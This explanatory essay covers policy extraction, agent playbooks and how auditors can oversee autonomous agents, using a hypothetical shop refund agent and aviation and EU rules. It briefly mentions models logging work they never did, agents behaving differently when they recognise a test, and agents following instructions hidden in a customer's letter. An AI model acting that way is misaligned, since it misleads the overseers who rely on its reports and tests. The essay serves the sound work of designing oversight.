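In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) extracted decision trees from networks that steer teams of simulated drones. With five drones, the trees' average fidelity to the networks was 97.9% on 20,000 held-out states.

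An average doesn't show where the disagreements are. Bastani and colleagues prove how much this can matter with an example that works like a corridor. An agent starts in the middle, with 49 rooms on each side. The trained policy walks left and, one room before the end, takes a side door to the largest prize. A slightly smaller prize is at the far right. A tree that always walks left agrees with the policy in 49 of the 50 rooms it visits, for a fidelity of 98%, but it misses the door and wins nothing. A tree that always walks right agrees only in the last room, for a fidelity of 2%, but wins nearly as much as the policy.

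In Farooq and Iqbal's simulation, about 68% of disagreements between the tree and the network occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7% when another drone was close enough to risk a collision. But fidelity alone gave no useful guarantee about the networks. At a rate of 2.1% per step, the tree and network disagree an average of 4.2 times in a 200-step run. If any disagreement might cause a collision, the upper bound on the network's collision probability is also 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

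Farooq and Iqbal therefore tested the networks in 10,000 simulated runs. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of them, close to the 0.3% they had calculated for the trees. That calculation relied on an estimated model of how neighboring drones behave. For seven drones, their worst-case allowance for errors in the model totals 1.68 percentage points, more than the 1% collision limit they were checking.

An extracted tree can also perform better than the original policy despite low fidelity. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to reroute power in a small simulated grid and extracted a tree with 199 nodes. The tree agreed with the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, yet it kept the grid running to the end in 59 of 100 three-week episodes, compared with 37 for the network. They think this is partly because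 the network was not fully trained and still chose some actions at random, whereas the tree always makes the same choice in the same state.

The tree relied mostly on how the grid's elements were connected, while the network relied mostly on how heavily loaded the lines were. Reading the tree would therefore mislead an engineer about how the network makes decisions. In one episode, the tree also briefly pushed a line to more than 120% of its limit.

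The tree's fidelity to the network matters most when the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, because the tree predicts the wrong behavior wherever the two disagree. If the operator runs the tree instead, fidelity matters much less, but people need to check the tree itself.

### Errors that copying adds or preserves

Bastani and colleagues did such a check on a simplified Pong, in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent's paddle. The network had played 50 test games perfectly, which is still consistent with a failure rate of about 6%. The extracted tree, with 31 nodes, also played perfectly. They then used a solver, a program that searched all allowed starting positions for one that leads to a loss. It found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss.

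The original network did not have this fault, so the extraction had introduced it. The researchers added one node to the tree and then proved, in about five seconds, that the corrected tree never loses. They could not prove the same for Atari's Pong because they had no exact model of how that game works.

A procedure that faithfully copies a learned policy also copies its mistakes. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports that agents trained on Pong can learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The game's built-in opponent always follows the ball, so both strategies work in training. When the researchers hid the opponent, a high-scoring network could no longer catch the ball. Images highlighting the parts of the screen that mattered to the network had not revealed the problem.

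The researchers discovered the problem by building agents that calculate named quantities, such as the distance between two objects, and choose actions with a decision tree. They corrected it by removing the opponent's paddle from the relevant inputs. A tree with 100% fidelity to the faulty network would have played just as badly without a visible opponent, but a reader could have seen that it relied on the opponent's paddle.

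### From agents' runs to fixed playbooks

Extraction gets harder as the number of inputs grows. None of the policies that Kohler and colleagues extracted could solve Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 input values, and a customer's letter can vary in far more ways. Developers of language-model agents therefore usually start from traces, the records of what an agent did in each run.

Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes a system that does this for incidents in Microsoft's cloud network. An unfamiliar incident goes to an agent, which can read data freely but needs a person's approval to change anything. If the repair works, software turns the trace into a reusable playbook. The software lists the tool calls, works out the conditions behind each branch and replaces details such as device names with variables. A playbook can then earn two promotions, for which Malik gives these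 default requirements:

| Promotion | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| From agent to hybrid, where the steps are fixed and a model only interprets or classifies | 10 successful runs, the same actions in at least 90% of runs, no safety violations, no recent override by a person |
| From hybrid to fixed code without a model | 50 successful runs, model classifications at least 99% consistent, rules that cover every input seen so far, human review |

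At both stages, the playbook must also pass tests that software generates from the successful traces. The system demotes a playbook that fails, breaks a safety rule or stops passing its tests. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and a fixed playbook could no longer read it. The system put a model back into the playbook to interpret the new format, then promoted the playbook again after a series of successful runs.

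Over eight months, the share of incidents handled by fixed code rose from zero to about 45%. Another 30% went to hybrid playbooks and 25% to agents. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, which implies that total spending on agents fell by about 40%. Malik, the paper's only author, works for Microsoft. There was no controlled comparison, so cheaper or better models may explain some of the savings.

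Malik argues that each promotion preserves or improves safety because fixed code is easier to reproduce and check. But reproducible code can still mishandle a case that never came up in the traces. By the same calculation as for the Pong games, ten clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, and 50 with a rate of up to 6%. The generated tests come from the same successful runs, so they are likely to miss the same cases. Malik acknowledges that a playbook can be promoted on too little evidence, and relies on human review and demotion to deal with this. Demotion works best for obvious failures like the one after the firmware update. If the update had swapped two columns of numbers, the playbook might have kept running with the wrong numbers.

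*TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. It makes one step depend on an earlier one only if the later step uses a value that nothing else could have supplied. On three runs in which an agent requested money through a payment app, it reduced 34 calls to 11 by dropping retries and repeated reading of documentation.

To test the workflow, they restricted it to the routes seen in two of the runs and ran it on the third. It passed 15 of 21 checks. All six failures came from a run whose recipient was in the phone's contacts but not on the app's friend list. The agent had not used the phone's contacts in the other two runs, so the workflow asked for help instead of guessing. Because the test used only three runs and some hand-written code, it gives little evidence of how often this would work. For another job, the system refused to produce a workflow because the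 traces didn't show whether the agent had added songs to a playlist or removed them.

El Yadouni and Li also point out that traces show only the route an agent took, so other routes might have worked too. They initially claimed that the workflow needed both address books, but the phone's contacts alone turned out to be enough for all three runs.

An HTN planner that already has a model of the available actions can learn a procedure from a single example. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) describes a planner that has to rescue Maria from a disaster area but has no method for doing so. It queries ChatGPT for a list of actions, such as flying a drone to her, picking her up and taking her to a safe haven. The planner uses its model to check that every action is possible and that Maria ends up at the safe haven. It then works backward through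 the actions to find what had to be true at the start, replaces the names with variables and stores the result as a new method.

When John needs rescuing, the planner can use this method without asking ChatGPT. In two planning domains, learning methods this way reduced calls to ChatGPT, and the planner solved at least as many problems. As with any HTN plan, though, the check covers only what the operators describe.

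### Whether programs cope better with new situations

Several papers from 2018 to 2021 reported that policies written as programs handled unfamiliar tasks better than neural networks did. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) revisited these comparisons in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* and found that much of the gap came from how the earlier researchers had trained the networks.

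In a car-racing game, for example, the original networks crashed on new tracks, while the programs drove more slowly and finished. When Rajabpour and colleagues halved the reward for forward speed, only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the easier training track, but about 70–75% of those also completed each of two new tracks. All four networks that learned a harder track completed both of its test tracks. In a grid world, the researchers gave a simple network only the programs' input (the neighboring cells) and its own last action. It kept its perfect scores on four of five tasks when the grid grew from at most 12 by 12 cells to 100 by 100. Neither approach was reliable in a parking task, where two of 30 programs and none of 15 networks solved all 100 test cases.

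Programs may still have an advantage when a task needs an exact algorithm. For a maze with few walls, a language model wrote a program that explores every cell one step away, then every cell two steps away, and so on. The program works on mazes of any size, while the networks mostly failed even on small ones. But it assumes the agent can jump between distant cells, which a real robot couldn't do.

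Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had a language model write game-playing programs that run without the model. Their three programs for Flappy Bird, in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, kept working under stronger gravity, added drag and narrower gaps. When other changes made a program fail, adjusting only its numbers often helped. Adjusting the numbers didn't work when gravity was reversed, because the program needed a different structure.

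What an agent can observe and is rewarded for seem to matter at least as much as whether it is a program or a network. Letting people check the procedure is therefore a better reason to extract one than the hope that it will handle new cases better.

### Who reads the result

Like XCON's rules, an extracted tree can be easy to follow for one decision but too long to read in full. In Farooq and Iqbal's trees, a single decision takes at most 15 tests, but a whole tree contains about 1,800 tests. Kohler and colleagues used computing time to estimate the effort of following one decision, and file size to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy. By file size, a small neural network could be easier to read than a tree. Both measures are only stand-ins for human effort, since nobody in the study read the policies.

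Farooq and Iqbal leave the full trees to verification software and suggest that auditors read only the parts, of 8–15 nodes, that lead to likely collisions. This makes the reading manageable, but auditors have to know in advance which danger they are looking for.

Playbooks are usually shorter, but they can leave out a step that never made a difference in the traces. If the refund agent handled 50 honest customers' claims correctly without checking their identity, the extracted playbook would have no identity check, and it would pass every test generated from those runs. A reviewer would find the gap by comparing the playbook with a list of what every refund requires, not by reading it line by line.

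## What overseers of autonomous agents can check

An auditor of the shop's refund agent could start with the same kind of list, because a refund has the same requirements however the agent works. But the agent's design affects how much of the list the auditor can check. Suppose the shop is choosing among its written refund program, a language-model agent that has the rules only in its prompt, and the same agent with a payment service that enforces limits.

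| | Written program | Free language-model agent | Language-model agent with enforced limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a run | Trace every route to a payment | Estimate failure rates from tests | Read the code for the limits and test the rest |
| During a run | Compare each step with the one the rules call for | Watch tool calls without a written path to compare them with | Have software block forbidden payments and hold large ones |
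| After a run | Repeat the run and find the rule responsible | Find out what happened, but seldom why | Confirm that each payment passed the checks, but seldom why the agent chose it |

### Before the agent pays anyone

In the written program, the auditor can search for every place that calls the refund function and work backward to see which checks come first. If one route skips the identity check, the auditor will find it even if no customer has ever taken it. In a larger program with several tasks running at once, like the Remote Agent's executive, the auditor would need a model checker.

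For the free agent, the auditor would ask for the test requests and results, the exact prompt and model version, and the test author's name. If the agent passed every test, the results would give at most an upper bound on its failure rate, and only if the tests resemble real claims and the agent behaves the same way when it recognizes a test.

If the payment service enforces the agent's limits, the auditor can check them by reading the service's code, which may be a hundred ordinary lines. It is harder to confirm that the agent has no other way to give away the shop's money. The agent might be able to issue gift cards, create discount codes or order replacements, and a $100 limit on refunds does not stop it from sending out a $900 television. The shop's own list of active accounts and keys may be incomplete, so the auditor should get the list from the companies that issued them.

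If the shop also requires the agent to follow a fixed sequence of steps, the auditor can confirm that no refund comes before the identity check. This wouldn't catch the mistake of the agent that refunded the blender instead of the kettle, because that agent followed the right sequence.

### While the agent is running

If each of the 10,000 monthly claims took six tool calls, an employee who spent ten seconds checking each call would need 167 hours a month, about one full-time job. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can overload their human overseers faster than people can intervene.

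Software can do most of the monitoring for a written program, because the rules determine the next step for every claim. When an agent chooses its own steps, an unexpected tool call could be a mistake or a sensible response to an unusual customer, and someone has to judge which.

Enforced limits reduce how much people have to monitor. The payment service can pay refunds of up to $100 and hold larger ones for an employee. The shop could also release all refunds at 6 p.m. Customers would wait a few hours longer, but if the agent approved forty refunds for the same kettle, an employee who noticed at noon could cancel them before any money was paid out.

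### After a disputed decision

Suppose a customer complains in March that the shop wrongly refused a refund in January. If the shop used the written program, the auditor can load January's version, enter the same inputs and find the rule that led to the refusal. This works only if the shop kept the order record as it stood in January.

The free agent may decide differently on a second run, and the provider may have withdrawn the model. If asked why it refused, the agent will give an explanation, but this is a new output of the policy, not a record of what caused the refusal. If the model is still available, the auditor can learn more by changing one detail of the claim and running each version many times. For example, if the agent refuses a claim in 30 of 100 runs when the customer writes in Spanish and in 5 of 100 when the same message is in English, the language probably affects its decision.

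For any of the three designs, the auditor would want evidence like this:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| What could have moved money? | The payment provider's list of active accounts and keys |
| Which rules applied that day? | Dated copies of the code, prompt, limits and model version |
| What information did the agent have? | The customer's messages and the tools' replies, as the agent received them |
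| What did the agent do? | The payment service's log and the bank statement |
| Did an employee review the claim? | A copy of the approval screen and the time spent on it |
| Was the decision right? | Returned goods, complaints and a fresh review of randomly chosen claims |

### Who writes the log

Suppose the log contains the line "identity verified". If the identity service wrote the line when it found a match, the check took place. If the language model wrote it, the auditor knows only that the model produced those words, and models sometimes report work they haven't done. The same mistake can also affect both the action and the record. An agent that confuses two order numbers will refund the wrong order and then log it as the right one.

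A written program and a learned policy both produce their own logs, but only the program has a line of code behind each entry that an auditor can read. If that line records "refund paid" before the bank confirms the payment, the auditor can see the mistake and a programmer can move the line.

The auditor can compare the agent's report with the payment service's log and the bank statement. If the agent reports a refund that isn't on the bank statement, the payment failed or was never made. A payment that appears on the statement but not in the service's log is more worrying, because it means money left by a route the limits don't cover.

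The shop should store the logs where the agent can't edit them. It can also add to each entry a code calculated from the previous entry. If an entry is changed later, it will no longer match the code in the next one. This reveals tampering, but not whether an entry was true when it was written.

### Why limits can work when the path is unknown

Nobody can list every conversation that might end in a refund. But if every refund has to go through the payment service, a check there also covers the conversations nobody foresaw. Suppose the shop sets a daily budget B for the agent. The service keeps a running total T, which starts each day at zero, and applies one rule when the agent requests an amount a:

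```
if T + a ≤ B:   pay a and add it to T
otherwise:      hold the request for an employee
```

The total starts below the budget B and no payment can raise it above B, so the agent can never spend more than B in a day. This is true however capable the language model is, and even if the model is following instructions hidden in a customer's letter.

The service has to check the total and update it in one indivisible step. Suppose the budget is $20,000, the total is $19,950, and two copies of the agent each request $50. If the service checks both requests before paying either, it will approve both and the total will reach $20,050. The Remote Agent got stuck because of the same kind of gap between a check and an action.

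### Permitted actions that add up to harm

With only the $100 limit on each refund, the agent could pay out $1 million on 10,000 claims without breaking a rule. It could also settle a $450 claim with five refunds of $90. A limit per order would prevent these split refunds, but not fraud by one person with twenty accounts. The daily budget caps the total daily loss from all these schemes. If refunds normally come to about $13,000 a day, a budget of $20,000 leaves some room for busy days. But it might hold up honest claims after the shop sells a faulty batch of kettles.

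Reid and colleagues point out that agents that are each safe on their own may not be safe together. For example, the refund agent might pay a customer $60 while a delivery agent sends the same customer a new kettle, with both agents staying within their limits. The shop could prevent this by making both agents check a shared record of each claim. It has less control if the customer's own agent also asks the card company to reverse the original charge at the same time. Reid and colleagues' later work describes failures between organizations that no single organization's controls can address.

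Some harms don't involve payments. The agent could reveal a customer's address, promise something the shop won't honor, or refuse valid claims. To find wrongful refusals, the shop could have employees judge a random sample of refused claims without seeing the agent's decision.

### People who approve by habit

Suppose an employee has to review 500 claims a month, and five of them are bad. If the employee approved every claim without looking, they would be right 99% of the time and might never notice a problem. A record of 500 approvals is therefore poor evidence that the employee reviewed each claim.

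The shop could test the reviews by planting false claims and blocking any payments on them. If the employee rejects 12 of 20 planted claims, the reviews catch an estimated 60% of such claims, but with only 20 tests the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

A clear procedure can make people less careful. In the apartment-price experiments described earlier, people who could see the model's formula were in some cases less likely to correct a serious mistake. If the shop's approval screen shows green ticks for identity, delivery date and price, a refund for the wrong item could get the same ticks as a correct one. The shop could instead show the customer's message next to the order and ask the employee to enter a refund amount before seeing the one the agent proposed. At three minutes per claim, this would take 25 hours a month.

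The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) raises similar concerns about aviation, warning that people may trust AI too much or too little and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. An employee who can carefully review 25 claims a day may approve nearly everything when 300 arrive each day.

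### Tracing aircraft software to its requirements

Aviation has long-established rules about what developers of critical software must show. Under the DO-178C standard, they trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to tests of that code, and from the code back to the requirements.

If the shop followed this approach, one of its requirements might be that an employee must approve any refund above $100. An auditor could trace this requirement to a line of code and to tests with prices of $100 and $101. Tracing from the code back to the requirements might reveal a forgotten exception for staff purchases that no requirement covers. The standard also calls for developers to measure which parts of the code their tests run, which would reveal the exception if it were untested. But the code and tests can all match a requirement that is itself wrong.

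Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that these methods don't carry over to neural networks. Nobody can link a requirement to particular weights. Measuring test coverage doesn't help either. Every input activates all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

EASA's alternative is "learning assurance", evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Developers must document their data, show that it represents the conditions of use, test the model on separate data and estimate how well it will handle new inputs. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA sets these objectives without specifying tools or methods for meeting them.

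The European rules are unfinished. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. In June 2026, it released draft guidance covering reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which includes planners that use written rules) and operations with no person present. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses to the comments and that a second proposal would adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

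The accompanying industry standard, ED-324, is late as well. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft due on December 31. The first version will cover only the less critical levels, C and D, and not levels A and B, where a software failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has worked case by case. It agreed with Collins Aerospace, where one of the paper's authors works, on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Pilots can ignore the suggestions, so the network falls under level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasizes the development process over the finished model. The shop would have a practical reason to prefer the FAA's emphasis, because it can test an agent built on a rented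 language model but has no records of how the provider trained the model.

### Logs and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. A refund agent would probably not be high-risk, but an agent that decided which customers could pay in installments might well be, because National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses.

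Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't bar an agent from writing its own logs, so a company could comply and still have weak evidence of what the agent did. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, override its decisions and stop it.

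These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit assessment and to August 2, 2028, for AI in certain regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. A private company's agent that enters service before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A company that replaces the agent's language model will therefore need to know whether this counts as a significant change.

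The Act's introduction also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act would probably impose neither duty on a simple program that followed a written rule to refuse installment plans by postcode, although discrimination law might still apply. The program's readable rules would make it easier to audit, but the Act would not require it to keep the records an auditor needs.

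### Proposals for agents that people can bound

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue for transparency and predictability with an example in which rejected applicants suspect a bank's mortgage software of racial discrimination. If the software is a complicated neural network, it may be almost impossible to find out why it rejected them, but an auditor might discover that a decision tree uses past addresses in poor areas. The tree is learned from data, so the argument supports readable systems whether or not people wrote them.

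*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, applies a similar idea to AI with general abilities. It proposes "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs" (artificial general intelligences). Developers would build such a system from parts they understand and keep its abilities roughly at human level. They would also need to understand the whole system well enough to rule out sudden changes in its behavior. The system should reason like a human, so a manager might be able to predict a refund agent of this kind much as they would an employee.

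*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), proposes an approach that would allow agents whose inner workings nobody can understand. It calls for a mathematical model of how the agent affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the agent meets the specification within the model. The daily budget is a very small example. The world model is a running total, the specification is that the total stays at or below B, and the proof takes one sentence. The safety theorem for ACAS X took the same form, with a model of flight and a definition of a near collision. City traffic or a company's dealings with its customers would need a far larger model.

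Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose finding patterns in a language model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as persistence in pursuing a goal, then using those patterns as adjustable controls to limit the traits. Regulators could, for example, cap a trait at a lower level in banking than in research. They say the approach still needs testing. Even if it works, an agent with little persistence could still make mistakes such as misreading an order number.

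### Learning, competition and mistaken specifications

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that building human knowledge into AI helps at first but loses in the long run to general methods that use more computing power, such as search and learning. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. This is a serious objection to Cognitive Emulation, because a system built from understood parts would have to compete with learned ones. One commenter on the forum version of *Cognitive Emulation* compares the approach to attempts to build AI before deep learning, and expects it to be harder than building other forms of AGI. Another notes that dividing a system into parts doesn't automatically make it interpretable, so developers would have to show that each design is interpretable.

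Sutton's argument is much weaker against limits on effects. The daily budget contains no knowledge of how to settle a claim, and it leaves the agent free to learn better ways to settle one.

Another objection is that nobody knows a procedure for many of the most valuable tasks. Chemists can't write down the steps for inventing a good drug, for example. An overseer can still limit what a drug-discovery agent buys, which computers it uses and whom it contacts. But the agent's main product is information, and a description of a dangerous molecule could do harm even if the agent buys nothing. Limits work best when an agent can do harm only through a few actions that software can recognize.

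Competition also discourages restraint. Conjecture withheld technical details because most other developers were racing to build the most powerful and general AI they could. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* asks whether the company's system would be safer or "just another horse entering the race", and warns that others might copy the design without the same caution. Similarly, a shop that holds refunds until evening may lose customers to one that pays within seconds. Rules that apply to every competitor, such as mandatory certification for airlines, reduce this pressure.

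A proof also can't correct a mistake in the specification. Suppose the shop specifies that refunds must go back to the card that paid for the item, and a verifier proves that the agent always does this. The proof would then guarantee that no customer whose card account has closed could get a refund through the agent. The model of the world can be wrong too, as it was when the developers of ACAS X left out parallel runway approaches. Auditors should look closely at complaints about decisions that passed every check, because the error may be in the checks.
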